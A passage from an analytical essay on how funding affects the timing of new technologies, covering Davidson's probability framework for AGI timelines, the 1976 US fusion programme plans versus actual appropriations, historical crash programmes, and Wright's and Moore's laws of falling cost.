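| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
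| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Counting each 1% increase in cumulative research as a trial makes sense under the research equation with rising difficulty (β above 0) and λ = 1, because each such increase then improves the technology by a fixed percentage. If every such improvement has the same chance of producing AGI, so does every 1% increase in research. Davidson rejected the simpler choice of counting each researcher-year as a trial because, when the field grows exponentially, that choice concentrates the probability around one date. He thought this unreasonable for someone so unsure of the difficulty.

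The central estimate for researcher-years is higher because AI research was growing unusually fast. Davidson assumed it grew 11% a year, based on the growth in published papers, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. His estimate would have been 3.2% if AI research had grown 3% a year, and 11% if it had grown 21% a year. Growth seven times as fast therefore makes the estimate only about three and a half times as high, partly because faster growth also means more trials have already failed.

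For compute, he considered two levels of spending on the largest training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. Averaged over several methods, the chance of AGI by that year was 11% at the lower level and 20% at the higher. The $100 million figure soon proved far too low, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs at about $500 million. One of his methods used a log-uniform distribution for the compute required, with 4% for each of 20 orders of magnitude and 20% for requirements beyond that range. Under this method, a thousandfold increase in spending raised the chance from 15% to 29%.

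In one calculation using Davidson's framework, the number of AI researchers grows at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI has still not arrived is 67% in 2100 and 60% after another 150 years, whereas continued growth would have lowered it to 50% by then. Cumulative research goes through only as many 1% increases in those 150 years as it would have in 47 years of continued growth. After 10,000 years of effort, the chance that AGI has not arrived is 51%, compared with 3% when each calendar year counts as a trial.

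By the same arithmetic, doubling the number of researchers in 2100 and then keeping it constant would only reduce the chance of failure after 150 years from 60% to about 59%. A higher level helps less here than in the earlier example because Davidson gives each doubling of research a much lower chance of success, initially about 6%.

### Limits, impossibility and visible progress

The log-uniform model no longer fits when people know something about the limits of D. A technology may need a predictable amount of routine work on top of a discovery of unknown difficulty. Brain emulation could be an example, since a project would still have to scan a whole brain after scientists understood how neurons work. If the routine work costs 100 years of the present budget, it moves the even-odds date in the earlier example from 180 to 280 years away with flat spending, but only from 46 to 54 years away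 with 5% growth.

Knowing an upper limit has the reverse effect. If a slow method is certain to work, the chance of success jumps when cumulative effort reaches the amount that method requires. When such an end point exists, Davidson recommends the log-uniform distribution over his own framework. His distributions have long tails, so they can only give a high chance of success by a distant end point if they put most of the probability close to the start.

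The technology may also be impossible. Cotton-Barratt accounts for this by multiplying the chance of success by p, the probability that effort up to y is enough. If p is 80%, the even-odds date in the example moves to 58 years with growth and 336 with flat spending. If p is below 50%, the chance of success doesn't reach 50% before the upper limit, however large the budget. Continued failure also raises the probability that the technology is impossible. In Davidson's calculation, a 20% weight on impossibility in 1956 rises to 23% by 2020. Including this possibility lowers his calendar-year estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

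Visible progress is a bigger problem for forecasts of dates. Researchers can often see that a solution is not close, but when spending is flat, the log-uniform and Pareto models both give the next year a higher probability than any later year. A participant in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, a discussion on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, objected that a forecast based on Laplace's rule gave too much probability to AGI within the next few months or years. He suggested moving the peak to a later date, with the probability declining after it.

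Cotton-Barratt accepts that the model can be badly wrong for goals that are clearly far off, such as sending people to other stars, and includes a correction factor for them. He argues that this error matters less to a funder, who wants to know how much difference extra money would make over the whole life of the problem. The near-term period in which success looks implausible has little effect on that answer.

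A date forecast depends much more on that period. If researchers can rule out success during the next doubling of cumulative effort, the time to even odds in the example rises from 46 to 53 years with growing spending, and from 180 to 263 years with flat spending. Davidson made a similar correction by assuming that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025, which lowered his overall estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. He also says his framework is of little use when people can measure how far a technology has come and how fast it is improving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip.

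A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argued that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" and called the repeated-trials framework "useless". Davidson replies to objections of this kind that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort required. Dividing the effort into smaller trials does not change his results, and he does not think another reasonable family of distributions would change them much either. However, the results depend heavily on the first-trial probability, which he chose largely by judgment. In the calendar-year version, values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 give a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

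Many technologies also need several separate breakthroughs. Suppose a technology has two independent parts, each with the same past effort, budget and range of difficulty as the single problem in the example. For even odds of finishing both, each part needs about a 71% chance of success. Reaching that chance takes 65 years with 5% growth and about 500 with flat spending. To match the growing budget, a flat one would have to be nearly eight times the present level, compared with four times for the single problem. The parts are unlikely to be fully independent, since parts of a technology usually share tools and ideas.

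### The trouble with a single best guess

Forecasters and funders often replace the range of D with one best guess, and people who work on research priorities have debated how misleading this is. Suppose the best guess is that a problem needs ten times the effort so far. The world is on course to reach nine times the effort so far by some deadline, and a campaign could raise that to eleven times. If the best guess were certain, the campaign would turn failure into success. In the log-uniform example, it raises the chance of success from 48% to 52%. A given increase in effort is likely to matter less when the range of possible difficulty is wider.

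Hardly anyone makes this mistake so explicitly, and a small rise in the chance of success can still be worth paying for. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of an extra dollar as

p·B / (R · ln(y/z))

where B is the annual benefit of a solution. For nuclear fusion, he supposes annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative effort has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22 to society. If reaching the same 50% chance took a 10,000-fold increase instead, the value would still be $11, because y enters only through its logarithm.

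The same error in y can change the arrival date far more when spending is flat than when it grows. If the upper limit in the earlier example is 10,000 times past effort instead of 100 times, the even-odds date moves from 46 to 92 years with 5% growth, and from 180 to 1,980 years with flat spending. A flat budget would have to be more than 21 times the present level to reach even odds in 92 years.

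## What funded programmes show about buying time

It is hard to measure how much time extra money saves, because each programme runs only once, at one budget. Planners sometimes estimate what the same project would cost at several speeds instead. The most detailed public example comes from nuclear fusion.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. A reactor has to heat a gas of charged particles, called a plasma, to about 100 million degrees and hold it together long enough for many nuclei to fuse. Magnetic fields can hold the plasma in place. Since the late 1960s the leading design has been the tokamak, a ring-shaped device that Soviet physicists developed.

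### The 1976 fusion plan

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy, ran the US fusion programme in the mid-1970s. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) contains five versions of the programme, which the planners called "logics". All but the slowest end with a demonstration reactor, a power station meant to convince electricity companies that they could build commercial ones.

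Logic I, "level of effort research", would fund research at an arbitrary level, and ERDA warned that a practical reactor might then never be built. Under Logic II, the moderate plan, funds would grow, but new projects would have to wait until money was available. Logic III, the aggressive plan, would start projects as soon as the science justified them. Logic IV, the accelerated plan, would work on many problems at once, with money only a secondary limit. Under Logic V, "maximum effective effort", the government would grant every reasonable request immediately and build each facility as fast as practical.

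The table gives the budgets for every third year in millions of 1978 dollars. ERDA's summary volume gives no yearly figures for Logic I. The last column shows what Congress actually provided, using figures from Rowberg (2000), *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, converted to 1978 dollars with his price adjustments.

| Fiscal year | Moderate (II) | Aggressive (III) | Accelerated (IV) | Maximum (V) | Appropriated |
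|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 437 | 650 | 325 |
| 1981 | 386 | 648 | 911 | 1,605 | 298 |
| 1984 | 413 | 650 | 1,013 | 1,829 | 303 |
| 1987 | 573 | 835 | 1,016 | 1,890 | 203 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 1,329 | 985 | 173 |
| 1993 | 663 | 899 | 742 | – | 161 |
| 1996 | 571 | 852 | – | – | 108 |
| 1999 | 824 | – | – | – | 96 |
| Yearly average | 580 | 739 | 923 | 1,548 | 216 (to 1998) |
| Total from 1978 | 16,238 | 15,514 | 14,766 | 20,129 | 4,542 (to 1998) |
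| Demonstration reactor | 2005 | 1998 | 1993 | about 1990 | none |

The accelerated plan would have cost 59% more per year than the moderate one but taken 16 years instead of 28, so its total cost would have been 9% lower. Much of the money in every plan goes to running the laboratories, and a shorter programme runs them for fewer years. ERDA estimated operating costs at $10.1 billion for the moderate plan and $8.3 billion for the accelerated one.

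Maximum effort would have saved only about three more years than the accelerated plan, for an extra $5.4 billion. Each additional year saved would have cost nearly twice the accelerated plan's average annual budget. Most of the extra money would have gone to construction, which rises from $5.7 billion to $10.8 billion.

The last few years are so expensive partly because some steps have to be done in sequence. The aggressive plan calls for three large machines, built one after another, on the way to a tokamak power station: a prototype or ignition reactor from 1979 to 1985, an experimental power reactor from 1985 to 1991, and the demonstration reactor from 1991 to 1998. Reviews of the physics and engineering determine whether the programme is ready for each step.

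ERDA also estimated how much the date depended on what those reviews found. The aggressive plan could skip a step and finish in 1995 if results were good by 1979, but it would need another large physics experiment first and finish in 2005 if they were disappointing. Technical results alone could therefore move the date by ten years, almost as much as the twelve years between the moderate and accelerated plans. ERDA pointed out that a programme could also aim for the same date with less money if it took the greater risk of moving to the next machine on weaker evidence.

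### What Congress paid for

The plan came at the end of a funding boom. The oil crisis drove an almost sixfold rise in the fusion budget, after inflation, between 1973 and 1977. The 1977 appropriation was about what the accelerated plan called for that year, but growth then stopped. According to Rowberg, the administration chose a slower pace, with budgets too small for a demonstration plant in the late 1990s. Appropriations stayed slightly above the moderate plan in 1978 and 1979 and fell below it in every later year for which he gives figures.

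By 1998, when the aggressive plan would have finished its reactor, the programme had received 29% of that plan's total. That was about as much as the moderate plan would have spent by 1988.

Congress tried to restore the faster schedule. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, *Public Law 96-386* (1980), called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980) describes remarkable agreement in Congress, although the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious.

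The planned funding did not arrive. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the planning group for the 1976 plan, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the Act envisaged a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. He writes that the government never implemented its provisions. President Carter had signed the Act just as the energy crisis was ending.

A government may reject a faster schedule because of its annual cost, even when it adds little to the total. In 1979 the Department of Energy estimated that a demonstration plant would cost $12.1 billion if it opened in 1995 and $11.9 billion if it opened in 2000, in 1981 dollars. Finishing five years earlier would have added less than 2% to the total, but annual spending would have exceeded $1 billion, compared with a peak of $700 million for the later date. Rowberg thinks this is probably why officials did not choose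 the faster schedule.

*A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (1990), signed by John Sheffield of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the heads of other fusion centres, put the whole cost of the US programme, from its beginning to a working demonstration reactor, at $29 billion in 1990 dollars, down from the equivalent of $36 billion in ERDA's plan. The new plan was narrower and relied more on other countries. The United States had already spent about $11 billion, which left $18 billion. Under the plan, the reactor would start in 2020 if annual budgets rose to about $600 million.

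In 1990 dollars, the aggressive plan called for spending about $30 billion from 1978 on. The estimated remaining cost had therefore fallen by about 40%, but the estimated wait had grown from 22 years to 30. The laboratory heads assumed less than half as much money per year as ERDA had.

Even this was too optimistic about budgets. A government advisory panel recommended a target of 2025, with funding rising from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. But Congress provided $244 million in 1996 and told the programme to concentrate on science instead of a schedule for building reactors.

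### Why a low budget may never be enough

If the aggressive plan's total was right and the programme had kept its 1998 budget of $99 million (in 1978 dollars), paying for the remaining work would have taken another 111 years by the formula T = D/R. ERDA was more pessimistic, warning that level-of-effort research might never produce a reactor.

The formula assumes a funder can buy progress in any quantity, but fusion needs large machines. ERDA estimated that building the demonstration reactor alone would cost $1.2 billion, about twelve years of the entire 1998 budget. A programme funded at the 1998 level spends most of its money on staff and existing equipment, and it cannot save up for the next machine because Congress votes funds year by year.

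Small shortfalls can also waste large past investments. In 1996, the government's fusion advisers considered how to run the programme on $250 million a year. Their conclusions, reproduced in AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report* (1996), included closing the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton early. TFTR had cost $1 billion and was in an unusually productive period. With about $25 million more a year for the programme, the reactor could have finished its most important experiments before closing.

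Like a laboratory that cannot quite afford its first electron microscope, fusion research needs enough funding to buy expensive equipment. A programme with a high level of spending can buy that equipment many years before one whose spending grows steadily from a low level.

### Would the money have worked?

The shortage of money explains why nobody built the demonstration reactor, but it does not show that full funding would have produced one in 1998. Nobody tested ERDA's dates by funding the programme at the budgets ERDA set out. The people who estimated those dates ran the programme and wanted it to grow, and the neat relation between cost and time in the table comes from their assumptions.

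Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), was more cautious. GAO's *Fusion* (1979) called the technology's commercial potential "unknown" because parts of the work were still basic research and researchers might not yet have found all the problems. At the time, officials expected to spend about $18 billion to develop a commercially practical reactor, and expected fusion to supply significant amounts of power between 2025 and 2050.

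GAO also looked at earlier predictions. In the 1950s, researchers had expected a demonstration reactor within ten years. In 1973, officials expected to reach scientific breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as it takes to create the conditions for it, in the late 1970s. By 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s, although cumulative spending on magnetic and laser fusion had grown to about two and a half times its level six years earlier. Funding in those six years had been nearly one and a half times the total for the 23 years before.

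The TFTR is a partial test of ERDA's plan, because it was the only major new machine in the tokamak sequence that the government built. Officials expected it to reach breakeven. Dean writes that it and its European and Japanese counterparts came close, but Rowberg reports that the best result on any large tokamak by 1999 was fusion power of about 0.6 times the heating power. He adds that a power station needs more than ten times the heating power. The TFTR was funded but still fell short of its goal, which suggests that ERDA underestimated the difficulty at least a little.

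Comparing American plans with American budgets also exaggerates the shortage. ERDA estimated in 1976 that the United States accounted for only a third of the working time spent on fusion worldwide. By 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than the American one, and they had not produced a demonstration reactor either.

However, cuts did not stop technical progress. The 1990 plan reports that power gain improved more than ten-thousandfold over 15 years, while budgets were mostly flat or falling. Much of this improvement came from machines that governments had started paying for in the 1970s, so results kept arriving for years after funding stopped growing.

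Fusion passed breakeven by a different method. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses a fuel pellet with lasers, got about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers used far more electrical energy than the fusion released. The facility belongs to the nuclear weapons programme, whose fusion budgets held up better. In 2004 Dean described its goal as igniting a pellet around 2010.

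No fusion power station exists yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, published in February 2026, lists three technical conditions that must be met before fusion can supply electricity to the grid. Only one project claims to have met the first and part of the second. The managers of ITER, a very large international tokamak under construction in France, announced a schedule in 2024 under which it should begin using deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power reactor, in 2039.

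The federal fusion budget was $790 million in both 2024 and 2025, and the Department of Energy requested $745 million for 2026 in its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. That $790 million is worth roughly $180 million in 1978 dollars, less than the moderate plan would have spent in any year. Private investors have added nearly $10 billion altogether, by the Fusion Industry Association's 2025 count. The 1976 plan still has no direct successor. Fusion Power Associates complained in *Magnetic Confinement Fusion Program Plan Posted* (2021) that recent strategy documents lacked the detailed costs and schedules that ERDA had worked out.

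### Crash programmes that reached their goals

Some governments have successfully paid to get a technology sooner. The best-known American examples had very different costs, but Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service found in 2009 that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of national output in their most expensive years. The other two shares in the table are rough calculations from total cost.

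| Programme | Cost | Share of US output | Time taken | Planned or usual time | Science done beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | about $2 billion | 0.4% in the peak year | 3 years, 1942–45 | British scientists in 1941 expected material for a bomb by the end of 1943 | Fission discovered in 1938, no chain reaction yet |
| Apollo | about $25 billion | 0.4% in the peak year | 8 years, 1961–69 | NASA's 1959 plan put a landing after 1970 | Physics known, large rocket engines in development |
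| Human Genome Project | about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | about 0.003% a year | 13 years, 1990–2003 | 15 years | Sequencing method from 1977, automated machines by 1987 |
| Covid-19 vaccines (Operation Warp Speed) | about $18 billion | about 0.09% | 11 months from the virus's genome to the first US authorisation | Often 10 years or more, about 4 for the mumps vaccine | Years of work on mRNA and on related coronaviruses |

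ERDA's maximum effort would have been a much smaller commitment than Apollo. Its spending would have peaked at $2.2 billion in 1983, or about 0.09% of US output in 1978.

The money mostly paid for duplicate efforts and early starts. The Manhattan Project's managers did not know which method of making bomb material would work, so they funded several ways of enriching uranium and also built reactors to make plutonium. The production plants took more than 80% of the budget, while the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, took a few percent. Covid-19 vaccine companies began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their products worked, and they overlapped trial stages that usually follow one another. Moderna and its government partners settled on a design within days of the genome's publication. Testing took most of the next eleven months and could not end until enough volunteers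 had caught the virus and doctors had watched for side effects. That wait was shortened by the high infection rate, which funding could not have produced.

Some of these programmes saved less time than their reputation suggests. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, during its race with Celera, but left about 8% of the genome to other researchers, who completed it by 2022. Apollo beat NASA's earlier expectations by at least a year or two, but nobody knows when an ordinary programme would have landed people on the Moon. The Manhattan Project has no slower version to compare it with, and it took longer than the British scientists had predicted.

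These four are not a fair sample either, because people remember the crash programmes that worked. From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft, half the nominal cost of the Manhattan Project, and never flew one under nuclear power. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, and after far more spending than any ordinary vaccine receives, there is still no licensed vaccine. The virus mutates quickly and can lie dormant in the body's own cells, so researchers face problems that developers of Covid-19 vaccines did not.

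Governments are more likely to start a crash programme when experts already think success is close. President Kennedy chose the Moon landing after asking his advisers which space goals the United States had a good chance of reaching first. Successful crash programmes are therefore mostly evidence about technologies whose difficulty people could roughly estimate. They give much less reason to think that a large budget could quickly deliver a technology that still needs a scientific discovery, or one whose difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

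### What a shorter schedule costs

Economists have tried to estimate how much it costs to speed up more ordinary projects. In *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer studied twelve American weapons programmes. On average, development cost 3.2 times the original estimate but took only 1.36 times as long as planned. Military buyers seem to have cared more about dates than about money, which makes these programmes useful for estimating the cost of faster development.

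They gave three reasons why hurrying is expensive. Engineers who start a later step before an earlier one has ended make mistakes they then have to correct. Managers who cannot wait to see which approach works have to pay for several. And adding people to the same task eventually brings less and less extra output. The Manhattan Project and ERDA's construction bill for maximum effort both show the cost of parallel approaches.

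In *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation* (1971), Edwin Mansfield and colleagues asked managers how much each of 29 innovations in the chemical, electronics and machinery industries would have cost if the firm had carried out the project faster or slower. In a 1989 review of this and other research, Samuel Graves estimated that each 1% reduction in time usually raises cost by 1 to 2%.

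These figures can be turned into λ, the returns to parallel effort. Let ε be the percentage increase in total cost for each 1% cut in time. Total cost C is then proportional to T^(−ε). Annual spending R is C/T, so it is proportional to T^(−(1+ε)). Solving for the time gives

T ∝ R^(−1/(1+ε))

and therefore λ = 1/(1 + ε).

If ε is 1, λ is 0.5, as in the earlier examples. If ε is 2, λ is about 0.33, so doubling the annual budget shortens a project by 21% instead of 29%, and halving its length takes eight times the annual budget instead of four.

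The fusion plan fits this range only at its expensive end. From the accelerated plan to maximum effort, time falls by 19% and cost rises by 36%, so ε is about 1.5 and λ about 0.4. From the moderate plan to the accelerated plan, both time and total cost fall, and λ is about 1.2. A single value of λ can therefore mislead, because if ERDA was right, extra money would have been very effective for a programme at the moderate level and much less effective for one that was already well funded.

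All of these values come from what managers and planners expected, since no firm develops the same product twice at different speeds. A simple comparison of finished projects would not solve the problem, because projects that run into trouble tend to be both late and expensive, which could make it look as if going faster saved money. The innovations Mansfield studied were also commercial products that firms already had a good idea how to make. The trade-off may be steeper in basic research, where nobody knows which steps can overlap.

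### When the money goes into salaries

A larger budget may also buy less research than it appears to, because most research spending goes on salaries, and some of an increase can go to higher pay for the same work. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee compared changes in federal research spending with the incomes of American scientists and engineers from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. Their pay rose when spending rose, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

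Training a scientist takes years, so a sudden increase in funding cannot quickly produce many more. Employers compete for existing scientists, and part of the new money goes to higher salaries for the same work. Goolsbee calculated that studies that ignore this rise in salaries may overstate the effect of government research spending by 30 to 50%. Private companies also have to match the higher salaries, so federal money can reduce how much research they do.

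If 40% of a budget increase went into higher pay and prices, a programme that doubled its spending would get only 60% more research. With λ = 1 for the research itself, a 100-year project would then take about 63 years, instead of the 50 it would take if the whole increase bought research. Some of the diminishing returns that economists measure may come from higher pay and prices, so it would be wrong to apply a low λ and then subtract the whole salary effect as well.

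Goolsbee's estimates are most relevant to increases over a few years. If higher pay lasts, it attracts students into the field, and the number of researchers can grow to match the funding. A budget that doubles and stays doubled for thirty years should therefore buy more research per dollar in its later years than in its first few. If the budget instead keeps doubling every few years, the supply of trained researchers never catches up.

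## Whether progress follows effort or the calendar

Some technologies cannot arrive until one of their inputs becomes cheap enough. For instance, neuroscientists might learn how to map a whole human brain decades before anyone could afford to do it. A forecaster needs to know why costs fall. People may get better at making something as they make more of it, in which case a flat budget slows the decline. But costs may also fall year after year regardless of how much anyone spends on that technology.

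### Two laws of falling cost

Moore's law in its general form says that cost falls by a constant percentage every year:

y = B · e^(−mt)

Here y is the cost of one unit, t is time in years, m is the yearly rate of decline and B is a constant. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, call such progress "inexorable" because it depends on time and not on anything people control.

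Wright's law replaces time with cumulative production, x:

y = B · x^(−w)

Every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. Theodore Wright proposed this rule in 1936 for aircraft, whose cost fell by about 20% per doubling, so w was about 0.32. Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a stand-in for effort. It is like the cumulative effort in the earlier formulas, but counts units made instead of money spent.

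Wright's evidence was narrower than the law now named after him. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed design and did not consider new designs. A technology that nobody has built yet has no cumulative production, so Wright's law is mainly useful there for inputs that people already make, such as chips or microscopes.

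### What happens when production stops growing

In 1979, Sahal showed that the two laws can describe the same data. Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, so that x = A·e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

y = B · A^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with m = wg. As long as production grows exponentially, both laws fit the record equally well, and nobody can tell from it whether the years or the units made costs fall.

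The laws disagree once production levels off. If production has always grown at rate g and then stays at its present level, the total so far equals 1/g years of present output. After t more years, cumulative production is 1 + gt times what it is now, so under Wright's law cost falls to

(1 + gt)^(−w)

of its present value. Each further halving of cost takes 2^(1/w) times as long as the one before. Under Moore's law, every halving still takes ln(2)/m years.

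For example, suppose production has grown by 10% a year and w is 0.5, so that cost falls by 29% with each doubling of cumulative production. Cost would then have fallen by 5% a year.

| Cost falls to | Moore's law, or Wright's law with continued growth | Wright's law, production flat | Wright's law, production flat at ten times the present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 14 years | 30 years | 3 years |
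| One quarter | 28 years | 150 years | 15 years |
| One eighth | 42 years | 630 years | 63 years |

Flat production has to be 2.2 times the present level to reach the first halving as early as continued growth would, 5.4 times to reach the second, and 15 times to reach the third.

Wright's law is a special case of the research equation with rising difficulty, where A is the amount that a dollar buys, β equals 1/w and λ equals 1. Taken literally, Moore's law means that λ is zero, because under that law a bigger budget doesn't bring any cost target closer.

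### Why most cost records cannot settle it

Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws, along with several others, on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, with records spanning 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted each law to the data available up to a past year and checked its forecasts against later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. They estimate that a typical forecast twenty years ahead is wrong by a factor of about three under either law.

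Sahal's result would lead us to expect the near tie, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The measured values of w were also very close to m/g. Few of the technologies ever had a large fall in annual production, so the good record of Moore's law gives little reason to trust it for a technology whose production has stopped growing.

They also tested a law under which cost depends only on *annual* production, as it would if the savings came from larger factories. Its forecasts were slightly worse at short horizons. This law would be the least favourable for a flat budget, because raising production would lower the cost once, and keeping it at the new level would lower it no further.

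*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) extended Sahal's result to costs that fluctuate randomly. On data for 51 products, the two laws again performed about equally well. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, their forecast errors have the same expected size. Wright's law can do clearly better only where production has been erratic.

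Earlier researchers disagreed about whether experience or time better predicts costs. According to Lafond and colleagues, Alberth (2008) found that experience worked far better than a time trend. But Magee and colleagues (2016) found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially, which favours the time trend. They measured experience by the number of patents per year, though, which may be a poor guide to effort.

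Statistical error ranges do not remove the problem either. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a trend with random shocks and tested it on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes in cost, is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock (and m no longer means the rate of decline). With shocks of 10%, twenty years of data and a twenty-year forecast, one standard error is a factor of about 1.9. That range covers bad luck and a badly estimated trend. It does not cover a change in the trend because production levelled off.

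Falling costs may also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose costs fall by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to production, buyers purchase 1.5% more for every 1% fall in price, and demand would grow by 2% a year even if prices stayed the same. Production then grows by 6.5% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative production would show a 27% fall with every doubling, although production had caused none of it. The economist William Nordhaus made this criticism in 2014. It means that a government could pay for a lot of extra production without getting the cheaper technology it expected.

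### American production in the Second World War

Researchers need an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to its costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American war production. Defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, then levelled off and fell as military needs changed. Price was an official criterion for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 it had been dropped and speed of delivery came first.

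Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to the peak, but the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. If the labour per car depended only on the current scale of production, it should have risen again when output fell.

In ordinary industries, such swings hardly affect cumulative production, because summing over many years smooths them out. According to a formula from Lafond and colleagues, if production grows by 10% a year on average and its growth typically varies by 20 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 4.5 points. War production started from a low base and changed so quickly that the swings remained visible in the cumulative total.

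They compiled three sets of records. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly aircraft made at particular plants, with some ships and Ford vehicles. The second has the cost of 523 military products, once early in the war and once late. The third has monthly price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department, seven of which they used in the main analysis.

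The statistical model combines both laws:

y = B · x^(−b) · e^(−at)

They estimated b and a from *changes* in cost, by measuring how much faster cost fell when cumulative production was growing quickly. They attributed any remaining steady decline to the passage of time.

| Records | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the decline from experience | Share from the calendar |
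|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches | 0.8% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and the passage of time contributed to falling costs "in roughly similar proportions". They had reached the same conclusion in an earlier version of the paper.

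The labour records are the strongest evidence that experience matters. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, they no longer found an effect of experience in the contract prices, but the result was too uncertain to rule one out. They also had to estimate how much of each product American industry had made before the war. With other estimates, the calendar often played a larger role, but its share stayed below about 70% under plausible assumptions.

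An earlier study, Mishina (1999), found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped growing when the plant scaled production down. Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern across their wider data. Their study covers mostly fixed designs in mass production, which is closer to Wright's original subject than to the invention of something new. They had no product-level data on research spending, and some of what they count as experience may be research that grew along with production.

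Even so, a mixture of the two laws gives a very different forecast from Wright's law alone. Suppose that half of the 5% annual decline in the earlier example comes from experience and half from the calendar. With production flat, cost would halve after 18 years, fall to a quarter after 39 and reach an eighth after 63, compared with 630 years for an eighth under Wright's law alone. At ten times the present level of production, the same reductions would take 7, 23 and 45 years. The higher level shortens the first halving the most, and after that most of the decline comes from the passage of time.

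How reassuring this is depends on what causes the trend over time, since time does not make anything cheaper by itself. Lafond and colleagues mention knowledge from other industries and better economic institutions as possible sources, and both depend on what other people do. Like the fall in chip prices, this outside progress may slow if the whole economy stops growing. In the example, the first halving would take 150 years instead of 18 if outside progress ended.

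Wartime data cannot show how fast technology would improve with time alone in a stagnant economy, because the whole economy was mobilising. Lafond and colleagues tested whether total war spending helped explain the fall in the cost of individual products and found no consistent effect. But they looked at month-to-month changes over about five years, and a new idea can take decades to spread between industries.

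### How much research a steady trend needs

Effort includes research as well as production. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research each trend required. Each two-year doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort rose and research productivity fell in every industry, product and group of firms the paper examined.

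Research effort here means the number of effective researchers, which is research spending divided by a scientist's wage. Keeping effort flat therefore requires a budget that keeps up with wages.

The chip figures allow a rough estimate of how long further gains in density would take if research effort stayed flat. Effort rose eighteenfold over about 45 years, or roughly 6.5% a year. If λ is 1, the formula for steady growth in the research equation gives a β of about 0.19. A thousandfold increase in density takes 20 years on the old trend. It would take about 41 years if effort stayed at its present level, and about 20 if effort doubled now and then stayed flat. A millionfold increase would take about 190 years at the present level, compared with 40 on the old trend. These estimates ignore physical limits, and in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence for the OECD,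 Clancy reports that few people expect chip density to keep growing at its old pace.

This estimate has the same weakness as Wright's law. Research effort and chip density both grew exponentially, so we cannot tell from the record alone whether the researchers caused the improvement. The record would look the same if density had simply risen with time while companies hired more and more people to little effect. Few would believe that about chips, since each new generation needed a great deal of engineering, but the true λ could easily be below 1. If it were 0.5, β would be about 0.09 and a thousandfold increase would take about 28 years with flat effort. Given the same record, a lower λ therefore implies faster progress on a flat budget and a smaller speedup from a larger one.

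### Constant gains from constant effort

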